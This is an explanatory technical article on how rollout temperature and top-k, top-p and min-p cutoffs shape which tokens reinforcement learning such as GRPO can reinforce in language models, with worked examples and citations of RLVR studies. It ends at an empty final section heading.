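# How rollout temperature and top-p or top-k cutoffs limit what reinforcement learning can reinforce in language models

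## How does a language model pick a token, and what does reinforcement learning do with the choice?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on text that the model itself writes. The model writes several complete answers to a prompt, called rollouts, and a grader scores them. An update then makes the high-scoring rollouts more probable and the low-scoring ones less probable. Because the update works on rollouts, the settings that control how the model writes them also determine what the update can act on directly. The most important settings here are the temperature, which changes how often unlikely words appear, and cutoffs such as top-k and top-p, which prevent the least likely words from appearing at all.

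### From scores to a token

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model chooses from a fixed vocabulary of them. Ruiz, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSampling*, give a vocabulary size of 151,936 for models such as Qwen3-8B. At every position the model computes a raw score, the logit, for each of these tokens. A function named softmax then turns the logits u into probabilities p:

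p_i = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new logits for the next position. The probability of a whole rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it.

Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. The support of a distribution is the set of tokens with probability above zero, so the support of plain softmax is the entire vocabulary. A whole output is also said to be in the support if each of its tokens had a probability above zero at its position.

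Temperature, written T, is the number by which the software divides the logits before softmax. Since exp(u/T) equals exp(u) raised to the power 1/T, the same operation has a simple form in terms of the original probabilities:

p_T(i) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Suppose that at some position the model gives token A a probability of 0.90, B 0.07 and C 0.03 at T = 1. At T = 2, the formula takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives 0.684, 0.191 and 0.125. At T = 0.5, it squares the probabilities before rescaling, which gives 0.993, 0.006 and 0.001. A is therefore 30 times as probable as C at T = 1, about 5.5 times at T = 2 and 900 times at T = 0.5. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, and no temperature above zero removes C from the support.

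### Cutoffs

A cutoff does take tokens out. It selects a set S of tokens to keep, adds up their probabilities to get the retained mass Z, and rescales:

q_i = p_i / Z if token i is in S, and q_i = 0 otherwise

The common cutoffs share this step, known as truncation, and differ only in how they choose S.

Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. In the example, top-k with k = 2 keeps A and B, whose original probabilities sum to Z = 0.97. Dividing by Z gives new probabilities of 0.928 for A and 0.072 for B, while C's probability becomes zero.

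*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p, or nucleus, sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. With p = 0.95, token A alone falls short at 0.90, but adding B brings the sum to 0.97, so the set is A and B, and C again gets probability zero. The set may hold one token where the model is nearly certain and hundreds where many continuations fit. The kept tokens always hold at least p of the total probability, whereas under top-k their share can vary widely, because k tokens may hold nearly all of the probability at one position and very little at the next.

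Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction m of the most likely token's (p_i ≥ m × max_j p_j). The developers of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models, added it as an alternative to top-p, with a default m of 0.05. In the example, the threshold is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, so min-p keeps B but drops C.

Tokens excluded by top-k or top-p have a probability of exactly zero. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for running language models, replaces their logits with minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the softmax gives these tokens zero probability and rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens to sum to one.

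### The order of operations

Users often combine a temperature with a cutoff, and the result depends on which is applied first. According to its documentation, vLLM uses a fixed order: temperature, min-p, top-k and top-p, then the random draw. If a user sets both top-k and top-p, the function described in vLLM's *topk topp triton* applies top-k first, then applies top-p to the k tokens that remain. vLLM's older engine also applied temperature before the cutoffs. By default, llama.cpp instead applies top-k, top-p and min-p, then temperature last, according to the guide *Sampling args in llama-server*.

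The three-token example shows how much this can change:

| Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change (T = 1, no cutoff) | 0.900 | 0.070 | 0.030 |
| Top-p 0.95 at T = 1 | 0.928 | 0.072 | 0 |
| T = 2, then top-p 0.95 | 0.684 | 0.191 | 0.125 |
| Top-p 0.95, then T = 2 | 0.782 | 0.218 | 0 |
| T = 0.5, then top-p 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p 0.95, then T = 0.5 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0 |

vLLM applies temperature before the cutoff. A high temperature lowers the combined probability of A and B to 0.875, so top-p also keeps C. A low temperature leaves A as the only possible token. If the cutoff comes first, temperature doesn't affect which tokens survive.

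Top-k keeps the same tokens at any temperature, because temperature never changes their ranking. Min-p can keep different tokens if it is applied after temperature. Its condition is then (p_i / p_max)^(1/T) ≥ m, where p_max is the top token's original probability, and this is the same as p_i / p_max ≥ m^T. At T = 2, a setting of 0.05 therefore acts on the original distribution like a setting of 0.0025, and C passes easily. So when a paper reports "top-p 0.95" or "min-p 0.05", readers can't work out which tokens the model could have produced unless they also know the temperature and whether it was applied before or after the cutoff.

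### Why people truncate

Holtzman and colleagues wanted to generate readable text with GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. They gave it the openings of web documents and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each method. When they always took the most probable token, about 74 percent of the passages ended in a repeated phrase. Sampling from the full distribution produced text that drifted into nonsense, including one passage that described a made-up species of bird.

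They blamed the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a very low probability but together are drawn too often. One bad draw also damages the text that follows, because the model has to continue from it. The effect shows up in perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the model (roughly, the number of equally likely options it faces at each token). Human text had a perplexity of 12.38. Sampling from the full distribution gave 22.73, and top-p at 0.95 gave 13.13. Top-k with k = 40 gave 6.88, which is far more predictable than human writing. A fixed k excludes reasonable words where many would fit, and where only a few fit, it can admit poor ones and raise their probability through rescaling.

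In that evaluation, Holtzman and colleagues wanted a score that combined human ratings with the probability that a method assigns to a text. Top-k and top-p at first scored close to zero, although people liked their output, because truncation gives the great majority of tokens zero probability. To get a usable score, the researchers had to mix the original distribution back in with a weight of 0.1.

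Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability, meaning that it could occur in the language the model imitates. On this view, the tail of low-probability tokens is partly an error in the model, which the cutoff corrects.

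All of this concerns generation from a finished model. Holtzman and colleagues presented nucleus sampling as a decoding method and judged it against human text. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own sampled text and scores that text with a reward. A token that human writers would seldom use may still lead to a high reward, so the reasons for cutting off low-probability tokens in generation do not automatically apply to training.

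### One step of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model's policy is its distribution over next tokens. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is one method for training a policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), which applies GRPO to Go, describes the method as widely used.

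A round starts with a frozen copy of the current model, called the old policy. The copy answers each question several times (64 in DeepSeek's run), and a grader scores every answer. DeepSeek used a trained reward model, but a program can grade answers that are easy to check. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a version in which a verifier gives 1 to an answer that matches the reference and 0 to any other.

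Next the trainer works out each rollout's advantage, which is how much better its reward is than a baseline. In GRPO the baseline is the average of the group, and the trainer also divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

In a group of four rollouts, three might open with token A and fail while one opens with B and succeeds. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.433, so the successful rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. In the basic form of GRPO, every token in a rollout receives the rollout's advantage, so a pointless aside in a correct answer gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem. DeepSeek also tried a variant that scores individual reasoning steps.

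The advantage depends entirely on comparison within the group, so people often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than earlier methods used, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. For the same reason, the model learns nothing from a group with identical rewards. *RePO* (2025) points out that the advantage is then zero for every rollout, which happens most with questions that are much too easy or much too hard, or when the model's answers have become too alike.

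Finally the trainer changes the model's parameters. Leaving aside refinements, it moves them in the direction

Σ advantage × ∇ log π(token | everything before it)

where π is the policy, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, and the sum runs over the tokens in the rollouts. A positive advantage raises the log-probability of the sampled token at that position and a negative one lowers it. In the example, B becomes more probable as an opening and A less so. No rollout opened with C, so C has no term of its own in the sum for that position. Its probability can still shift, since the three must sum to one and all of them depend on the same parameters, but no reward for C is behind the shift.

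GRPO takes two refinements from an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO multiplies each token's advantage by a ratio, the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old policy, to correct for the samples having come from the old policy. It also clips this ratio to a narrow band around one, say 0.8 to 1.2, so that moving a token's probability further in the favoured direction on one batch doesn't improve the objective. GRPO omits PPO's value function, a second learned model that estimates the baseline, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes. GRPO also usually adds a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. DeepSeek made only one update after each round of sampling, so the current and old models were identical when the trainer computed the gradient, the ratio was one, and the clip had no effect.

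DeepSeek's researchers also broke training methods down into a data source, a reward and an algorithm that combines them. Sampling settings are part of the data source, and an experiment on a 1.3-billion-parameter model suggests that the source matters. The researchers fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, drawn either from the initial model or from the current model during training. The two runs performed similarly early on, while the two models still resembled each other, but the run with fresh samples later performed clearly better.

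### Sampling policy and trained policy

The GRPO formulas use a single symbol, π_old, for both the distribution that generates the rollouts and the denominator of the ratio, but in a working system these can be different distributions. The sampling policy generates the rollouts, with temperature and cutoffs applied. The trained policy is the one whose log-probabilities the trainer computes and updates, and the trainer may well compute them with a plain softmax over the full vocabulary. The word "old" refers only to the age of the parameters, and a cutoff in the sampler makes the two policies differ even when their parameters are identical.

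The importance weight corrects for the gap. It is the trained policy's probability of a sampled token divided by the sampling policy's. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) describes these weights in GRPO as a way to approximate the update that rollouts from the current policy would have given. With top-p 0.95 at T = 1, the sampler draws A with probability 0.928 while the trainer's softmax gives it 0.90, so A's weight is 0.90 / 0.928 ≈ 0.97. B has the same weight because the cutoff divided every surviving token's probability by the same Z.

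The log-probabilities that sampling software returns may not show this difference. By default, vLLM computes them from the raw logits, before temperature and cutoffs, so it returns log 0.90 for token A even though it sampled A with probability 0.928. A trainer that uses 0.90 as the denominator gets a ratio of 1, when the correct weight is 0.97. Users can instead request "processed" log-probabilities, which reflect the distribution after temperature and cutoffs. The trained policy gives token C a probability of 0.03, but the sampling policy gives it zero, so C never appears in a rollout and has no weight to correct.

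## Can training reinforce a token that the cutoff removes?

A reward can't directly reinforce a token that the sampler never draws. This limit is exact for a given context and set of weights, but it loosens over a training run because the set of tokens that the cutoff removes changes as the model changes.

### What one sampled token does to every logit

Suppose the sampler drew token s at some position. The trainer's softmax gives s the log-probability

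log π(s) = u_s − log Σ_k exp(u_k)

The sampled token's own logit appears in the first term, and every token's logit appears in the sum. The derivative with respect to the logit of any token j is therefore

∂ log π(s) / ∂u_j = 1[j = s] − π(j)

where 1[j = s] is 1 if j is the sampled token and 0 otherwise. Since the update weights the gradient by the advantage, logit j moves in proportion to

advantage × (1[j = s] − π(j))

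Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) state the same rule as a lemma in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* and use it to track how probability moves between tokens during training.

For the sampled token, the bracketed term is 1 − π(s), so a positive advantage raises the token's logit, and by more when the token was less probable.

For a token that the sampler didn't draw but that is still in the trainer's softmax, the bracket is −π(j). A positive advantage therefore lowers the token's logit and a negative advantage raises it, in proportion to the token's current probability.

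Some trainers use mask replay, which also excludes from the trainer's softmax the tokens that the sampler's cutoff removed. *Stale but Stable* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as setting the excluded logits to minus infinity. An excluded token has π(j) = 0 and can't be sampled, so both terms in the bracket are zero and its logit gets no direct update.

With the probabilities from before (A 0.90, B 0.07, C 0.03), the logits move as follows, up to the learning rate:

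| Sampled token and advantage | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, +1, full softmax | −0.90 | +0.93 | −0.03 |
| B, −1, full softmax | +0.90 | −0.93 | +0.03 |
| B, +1, C masked in the trainer | −0.93 | +0.93 | 0 |
| C, +1, full softmax | −0.90 | −0.07 | +0.97 |

Only the last row contains any information about C. In the first two rows, C moves by 0.03 because B did well or badly, and it would move by the same amount however good or bad C was.

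In GRPO even this small movement often cancels. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so where all the rollouts share the same context, as at the first token, the −π(j) terms also sum to zero. Each token's net movement is then the sum of the advantages of the rollouts that chose it. In the earlier group of four, where only the rollout that opened with B succeeded, the net movement is −1.73 for A, +1.73 for B and zero for C. The cancellation is exact if every rollout carries the same weight, but only approximate in the common form of GRPO, which divides each rollout's terms by its length. Once the rollouts have diverged, most contexts belong to a single rollout, so the terms there don't cancel.

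### A reward that only C can earn

Now suppose the grader gives 1 to a rollout that opens with C and 0 to every other rollout, and the sampler uses T = 1 with top-p 0.95. The cutoff keeps only A and B, so every rollout scores 0, every advantage is 0, and no logit changes. The next round starts from the same weights with the same two tokens available, so neither larger groups nor a longer run helps. A penalty for drifting from the reference model doesn't help either, because the penalty is already at its minimum when the model hasn't moved from the reference.

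Without the cutoff, each rollout has a 3 percent chance of opening with C. A group of 64 contains at least one such rollout with probability 1 − 0.97^64, or about 86 percent. For a group of 8 the chance is only about 22 percent, but a run with many groups would still sample C soon. When exactly one rollout in 64 opens with C, the mean reward is 1/64 and the standard deviation is 0.124, so that rollout gets an advantage of +7.94 and each of the others gets −0.13. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success a large weight, so the probability of C can grow quickly once the sampler has drawn it a few times.

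Importance weights can't correct for the difference between these two runs. The trained policy in the truncated run still gives C a probability of 0.03, so its true expected reward is 0.03. But the estimate from the truncated rollouts, even with correct weights, is 0.90 × 0 + 0.07 × 0 = 0. Truncation here violates a condition that Yang and colleagues state for their analysis, that the sampling policy must have positive probability wherever the trained policy does. A full softmax meets this condition, but top-k and top-p can violate it.

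### How an excluded token can return

The example is this strict because no other token earns a reward. In most training, some of the available tokens earn more reward than others, so the distribution changes and the sampler computes a new cutoff from it.

Give B partial credit of 0.5, leave A at 0, and let C still be worth 1 if the sampler ever draws it. Treat the three logits as free parameters. As long as C is absent, each group lowers A's logit by exactly as much as it raises B's, and C's logit stays where it was. After a total shift of x the three probabilities are in the ratio

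0.90·e^(−x) : 0.07·e^x : 0.03

C's share grows at first because A loses more weight than B gains. When A has fallen to 0.70 and B has risen to 0.25, C is at 0.05. Beyond that point, A and B add up to less than 0.95, so top-p includes C. A group of 64 then contains C about 96 percent of the time, and since C has the highest reward, training reinforces it directly. If the sampler kept missing C, its share would peak at about 0.056, and it would drop out of the nucleus again when B reached 0.70.

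So C returns here without ever having been rewarded, because rewarding B took probability away from A. C can also return under mask replay. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes training a computer-use agent, specifies that replay uses the token set recorded with each rollout rather than a new nucleus built from the trainer's current logits. Existing rollouts therefore keep their original masks, but each new rollout records its own, and once that mask includes C, the trainer can reinforce it.

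The nucleus can also shrink. If A had earned the partial credit instead of B, A's probability would soon have passed 0.95, leaving A as the only token in the nucleus. Every rollout would then sample A at this position, so training could no longer compare rewards for different openings.

Negative advantages can also raise the probability of excluded tokens. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) separates updates on correct answers from updates on incorrect ones, and finds that penalising a sampled token raises all the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities. Yao and colleagues conclude that the other tokens' probabilities rise in the same way. The claim is right for logits, but whether it holds for probabilities depends on which token is penalised.

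If the sampler draws A, with an advantage of −1 and a step size of 0.1, C's probability rises from 3.00 to 3.03 percent. If it draws B instead, C's logit still rises a little, but A's logit rises thirty times as much, and C's probability falls to 2.79 percent. For a small step, a penalty on the sampled token s raises the probability of an unsampled token j only if π(s) + π(j) is greater than the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. Here that sum is 0.816, which A and C together exceed but B and C together fall far below. Penalties on the dominant token therefore raise the tail's probability, while penalties on a minor token lower it further because most of the freed probability goes to the dominant token.

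Mask replay weakens this effect but does not remove it. It eliminates the direct push on C's logit, but a penalty on A still lowers A's logit, so C still gets a larger share of the probability in the full softmax. In the example, C rises to 3.02 percent with mask replay and 3.03 percent without it.

**Shared parameters.** Real models don't have a separate logit to adjust for each context. A typical language model computes the logit of C as the dot product of two vectors, one that belongs to C and is the same everywhere, and one that represents the current context:

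u_C = w_C · h

Suppose C is a likely token in some other context h′, the sampler draws it there, and the rollout succeeds. The update moves w_C in the direction of h′, which changes C's logit in the original context by

step size × advantage × (1 − π(C | h′)) × (h · h′)

If the two contexts have similar representations, the dot product is positive and C becomes more probable in the context where the sampler could not have drawn it. The contexts also share the layers below the last one, so the true effect is more complicated than the formula. Training can also make C less probable there if C does badly elsewhere. Mask replay doesn't prevent these changes, because C was inside the nucleus in the context where it was rewarded. Whether C returns therefore depends on how the model generalizes, not on the cutoff alone.

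A model may still earn a reward after a cutoff removes a token, because the reward usually depends on what the whole output achieves. If it can't write "however" at some position, it may be able to write "but", or to spell out "however" from smaller pieces. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a dice task whose reference answers were fractions written with a slash, while the untrained model often wrote the same fractions in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The researchers extended the grader to accept both. A cutoff could block the answer if it removed the only notation a grader accepts, but a grader that accepts both leaves the other notation available. Mask replay doesn't change this, since the alternative wording consists entirely of tokens that the sampler can draw.

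The limit applies to updates that work through sampled tokens, but some training objectives also include terms computed over the whole vocabulary. An entropy bonus, for example, rewards the model for spreading out its next-token distribution. In the example, a bonus computed over the full softmax lowers A's logit by 0.25 and raises C's by 0.09 per unit of bonus, regardless of whether C is a good choice. In *NorthCUA Technical Report*, the entropy term and the policy ratio have separate mask settings, so a reader can't infer from mask replay on the main loss whether the bonus still affects excluded tokens.

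Distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities, can also train tokens that the cutoff removes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a student that generates rollouts with top-p 0.99 and a loss that compares student and teacher over the full vocabulary at every position visited. This loss directly compares their probabilities for a token outside the nucleus each time a rollout reaches that context, which a loss on sampled tokens alone would not do. Because the contexts still come from truncated rollouts, the student can learn that the teacher assigns a high probability to an excluded token, but it gets no practice at what to write after that token until the sampler can draw it.

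### Exactly zero, and too rare to sample

Researchers also dispute whether reinforcement learning can teach a model anything its base model couldn't already do, but most of that larger dispute has little to do with cutoffs. Wu and colleagues start from a theorem about support, under which training on the model's own samples can't discover a correct output if the base model gives it a probability of exactly zero. They add that softmax models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero in practice.

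A top-p sampler gives tokens outside the nucleus zero probability in the sampling policy, but a later nucleus can include C. The theorem therefore describes the first round of truncated training well, but it is too strict for the whole run because it assumes those probabilities stay at zero.

For ordinary softmax models, Wu and colleagues replace "zero" with "below a small threshold", for instance 0.0001. A question then counts as out of reach if the model is unlikely to solve it within a realistic number of attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability s, then n independent attempts contain at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. By the same formula, after 8,192 attempts without a success, the 95 percent upper bound on s is still about 0.00037. At that rate, a group of 64 rollouts would contain a success about 2.3 percent of the time, or once in 43 groups. A training run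 that returned to such a question often enough could find the answer and reinforce it, but it could not sample a token outside the nucleus until the nucleus changed.

In one of the puzzle tasks, correct answers went from rare to common after prolonged reinforcement learning. The task is to colour a graph with 20 vertices so that no two connected vertices share a colour. The base model almost never succeeded in a single attempt, but it solved 19 percent of the puzzles with 64 attempts at each and 90 percent with 4,096. ProRL, the version trained with reinforcement learning, solved 88 percent at the first attempt. The base model could therefore already produce correct answers, but too rarely for a small test to detect. Wu and colleagues hypothesise that it could already do the separate steps and that training made it reliable at combining them.

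Across the study's wider set of tests, every model stopped solving more questions in total than it started solving after reinforcement learning. The tests compared models before and after training on the same questions, with up to 8,192 attempts per question, and counted a question as solved if any answer passed. An early ProRL model and its base both solved 2,400 questions. The trained model also solved 36 that the base had missed, but it failed 163 that the base had solved, and neither model solved the other 805. The difference was sometimes small, as with a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model that gained 16 questions and lost 23.

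The losses can also build up over a run. Wu and colleagues tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model through training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Between steps 30 and 300, the number of newly solved olympiad problems fell from 13 to 5, and the number the model could no longer solve rose from 22 to 61.

Reinforcement learning that only reweights existing answers need not cause these losses. Wu and colleagues work out the ideal case, in which the update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so the chance of solving a question within any given number of attempts can't fall. Actual training reinforces only the correct answers sampled in a group. As the table of logit updates shows, reinforcing each one takes probability from the alternative tokens at its positions, including tokens that would have led to other correct answers. An approach that appears once in 5,000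 attempts will mostly lose probability this way. It can fade without a cutoff, although a cutoff would reduce its remaining chance to zero.

In Wu and colleagues' study, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was given 256 attempts at each olympiad problem. It gained 25 problems and lost 61 after DAPO, which trains on the model's own samples. After supervised fine-tuning, which can use text from outside the model, it gained 49 and lost 25. These results are consistent with the idea that training on a model's own samples narrows it, but the two recipes also differ in other ways, and Wu and colleagues say that isolating a cause would take matched experiments.

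The evaluation settings also limit what we can learn from these counts about exact zeros. Wu and colleagues sampled every model at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95. In the three-token example, those settings leave only A if the software applies temperature first. The evaluation's own cutoff may therefore have removed correct answers to some of the questions that a model never solved. On a task about power functions, ProRL's success rate reached 90 percent at 8 attempts and stayed there through 1,024, while the base model reached 100 percent at 32. The plateau could mean that training had made the remaining correct answers extremely rare, or that they fell outside the nucleus used for testing. Repeating the test at temperature 1 without a cutoff would help distinguish these explanations.

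Their entropy measurements give some indication of whether the nucleus grows or shrinks during training. The average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52 in ProRL and from 0.18 to 0.29 in a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO. It fell from 0.37 to 0.23 in AceReason-7B. Higher entropy usually means that top-p keeps more tokens, so training may have readmitted some tokens in the first two models and excluded more in the third. But these are averages over all positions, so we can infer little from them about any particular token.

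### Why a longer run might recover what a short one loses

Yao and colleagues argue that shrinking and expanding are two stages of the same process. They compute the average update to a token's logit when the sampler uses the full softmax. In simplified form, for token v, it is

step size × π(v) × (advantage of v − average advantage under π)

The factor π(v), the token's probability, matters most. Training hardly changes the probability of a very unlikely token, however good the token is, because the sampler hardly ever draws it. The paper states that with a finite number of samples, training effectively omits such tokens.

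One simulation uses a model with only three possible actions. One action is likely and earns a moderate reward, one earns nothing, and one earns the highest reward but starts with a low probability. Early in training, the sampler mostly draws the first two. The moderate action gains probability at the expense of the unrewarded one, while the best action's probability barely changes. If training stops here, the model has concentrated its probability on fewer actions. If training continues, the moderate action's probability approaches one and stops growing, because its update contains the factor 1 − π, where π is that probability. Most sampled groups now contain only the moderate action and produce no update. When a group also includes the best action, the moderate action has the lower reward and gets a negative advantage, so probability starts to shift to the best action.

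Their experiments with language models test a related idea, keeping only the updates with negative advantage. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems and measured how many test problems it solved within 256 attempts each. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model and the model trained with ordinary GRPO both solved 46.7 percent, while the model trained only on negative-advantage updates solved 66.7 percent. With a single attempt, the two trained models performed almost the same, solving 9.2 and 9.5 percent.

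These tests are small, and the difference on the AIME is six problems out of 30. Ordinary GRPO also didn't narrow the model on every test. On the 2024 AIME, it raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 66.7 to 73.3 percent, matching the penalty-only version. But on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, its share fell from the base model's 100 percent to 90.6 percent, while the penalty-only version stayed at 100.

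The second stage depends on the sampler occasionally drawing the best action after another action has become dominant, and a top-p cutoff can prevent those draws. Suppose the moderate action has reached a probability of 0.97 and the best one is at 0.01. With full sampling, a group of 64 contains the best action about 47 percent of the time, so recovery can begin within a few groups. With top-p 0.95, the moderate action alone fills the nucleus, so every group is identical at this position and the rollouts provide no signal for moving away from it, however long the run continues. The best action can return only if updates from other contexts, or a term such as an entropy bonus, bring the dominant action back below 0.95.

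## How much behavior does a cutoff remove from a long output?

A reasoning model may write ten thousand tokens before it answers, and the sampler applies its cutoff at each one. The excluded tokens usually have little probability at any one position, but the chance that the model would avoid all of them without a cutoff shrinks as the output gets longer. A cutoff can therefore rule out nearly every exact text the model might otherwise have written. It may remove much less of the model's behavior, because a model can usually do the same thing in many different words.

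### Confident positions and uncertain ones

Top-p leaves the fewest choices where the model is most confident. If one token has a probability of 0.97, a top-p of 0.95 keeps only that token. The other tokens share the remaining 0.03, so without the cutoff, one of them would be sampled in about 246 of every 8,192 rollouts that reach this position. At a flat position where 1,000 tokens each have a probability of 0.001, the same setting keeps 950 of them, so top-p can keep tokens that are much less likely than ones it removes elsewhere.

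*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) reports that after "My name", GPT-2 assigns "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p 0.95 excludes "was" and "'s", which are also good continuations. A fixed probability floor, which keeps every token above some small value, would avoid this. Min-p at its common setting of 0.05 would still exclude them, because its threshold here is 0.048, which is more than the combined probability of all the other tokens.

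Positions like this are very common in reasoning text. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of the next-token distribution at more than a million positions in Qwen3-8B's answers to AIME problems, sampled at temperature 1. Entropy was below 0.01 at about 50.6 percent of the positions and above 0.672 at only 20 percent. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.693.

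An entropy below 0.01 means that the top token has a probability of at least 0.998. So at half the positions or more, either top-p 0.95 or top-p 0.99 would have left this model a single token. The true share for 0.95 is probably higher, since any entropy below about 0.198 guarantees a top token with a probability above 0.95. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar pattern, where the 60 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total entropy.

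At most confident positions, the model is finishing something it has already begun. Wang and colleagues found the lowest average entropy in word endings, pieces of code and parts of mathematical expressions, and the highest in words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", which often start a new line of reasoning. Many of the tokens top-p excludes at confident positions are therefore likely to be misspellings or broken formulas, though it would also exclude a correct but unexpected continuation.

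The most uncertain positions seem to stay mostly the same during training. After Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen3-14B base model for 1,360 steps, about 87 percent of the positions in the top 20 percent by entropy were the same as before. A token can return when the nucleus widens, and this result suggests that the nucleus tends to stay widest at the same positions. But the comparison uses ranks, so entropy could still have risen or fallen at all positions.

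They also tried updating the model only on the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy. For Qwen3-32B, this scored about 11 points higher on the 2025 AIME than updating on every token, while training on only the other 80 percent gave much worse results. At confident positions, the sampler almost always draws the top token, with or without a cutoff, so this experiment provides little evidence about the reward a rare alternative would have received. The results therefore don't show that a cutoff at those positions is harmless.

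Top-k has the opposite pattern, removing little probability at most positions and much more at the most uncertain ones. *CreditFilter* (2026) measured how much probability four candidate tokens held at each position. The four held at least 96 percent outside the most uncertain 30 percent of positions. In the most uncertain group, they held only 69 percent in correct answers and 48 percent in wrong ones, so limiting a sampler to those four would have removed about a third to a half of the probability there. An average over all positions can hide these losses. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) found that 16 tokens held most of a teacher model's probability on average, but a cutoff at 16 tokens could still remove much of the probability at a few uncertain positions.

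Li, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, expect a wider top-k to matter most at those uncertain positions. They reason that widening the set can add a different approach to the problem where several continuations are plausible, but mainly adds very unlikely tokens where the model is confident. One version of their sampler therefore keeps only 10 tokens when the entropy of the 20 most likely is below 0.25, and more otherwise.

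### Rare and excluded tokens

A very unlikely token and an excluded one look the same in a small sample, since neither appears. Over a whole training run they can be very different. Suppose, for illustration, that a behavior starts with an opening token of probability 0.00001, and that each training batch has 8,192 rollouts:

| | One batch | 1,000 batches |
|---|---|---|
| Expected appearances, full sampling | 0.08 | 82 |
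| Expected appearances, token below the cutoff | 0 | 0 |

With full sampling, most batches don't contain the token, but each of its 82 appearances gives the trainer a chance to reinforce it directly. The zero counts under top-p sampling hold as long as the nucleus stays the same.

The calculation assumes that the probability stays at 0.00001, though it could fall as training reinforces other openings.

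If a behavior needs several unlikely steps, removing the cutoff may make almost no practical difference, because the behavior would still be too rare to appear in training. With two steps of probability 0.00001 each, the chance per rollout is 10^-10, and the expected number of appearances in 1,000 batches (about 8.2 million rollouts) is 0.0008. In a run of that size, removing the cutoff starts to matter when the behavior's total probability is around one in ten million.

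*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) measured the probability of the first token of an answer in several models. In Gemma4-31B-it, the most likely first token had a probability of 99.5 percent, about 3 million times that of the token ranked twentieth. In Qwen3.6-27B, it had a probability of 97.4 percent, about 260,000 times that of the twentieth. At those rates, the twentieth token would start an answer about 3 times in 1,000 batches sampled without a cutoff from the Gemma model, and about 31 times from the Qwen model. A top-p cutoff of 0.95 would leave only the most likely first token in each model.

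The rare openings were not much worse. When the researchers forced models to begin with each of the 20 most likely tokens, the rate of correct answers differed by at most 6.3 percentage points across nine combinations of model and dataset. So an opening's low probability is a poor guide to how well the rest of the answer will go. Losing the rare openings would not by itself reduce accuracy much, since the most likely opening works about as well.

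The concentration may come largely from earlier training. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base version of Gemma4-31B spread its probability more evenly over openings, and its less likely openings led to fewer correct answers. The same top-p setting can therefore exclude more openings when reinforcement learning starts from an instruction-tuned model than from a base model.

Many behaviors don't have to start with the first token. A model can decide to check its work, or to try another method, at almost any point in a long answer. If a rollout has 10,000 positions and the behavior can start at each with a probability of 0.00001, the chance that it starts somewhere is

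1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5 percent

A batch of 8,192 rollouts would then contain about 780 with the behavior on average, compared with 0.08 if the behavior could start only at the first token. If the cutoff excludes the token that starts the behavior at all 10,000 positions, no rollouts would contain it.

More realistically, the probability varies from position to position. Suppose the token that starts the behavior has a probability of 0.01 at ten uncertain positions, where the cutoff keeps it, and 0.00001 at the other 9,990, where the cutoff excludes it. With full sampling, the behavior starts in about 18 percent of rollouts. With the cutoff, it still starts in about 10 percent, even though the token is unavailable at 99.9 percent of positions. That is easily enough for training to reinforce the behavior.

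### Losses over thousands of tokens

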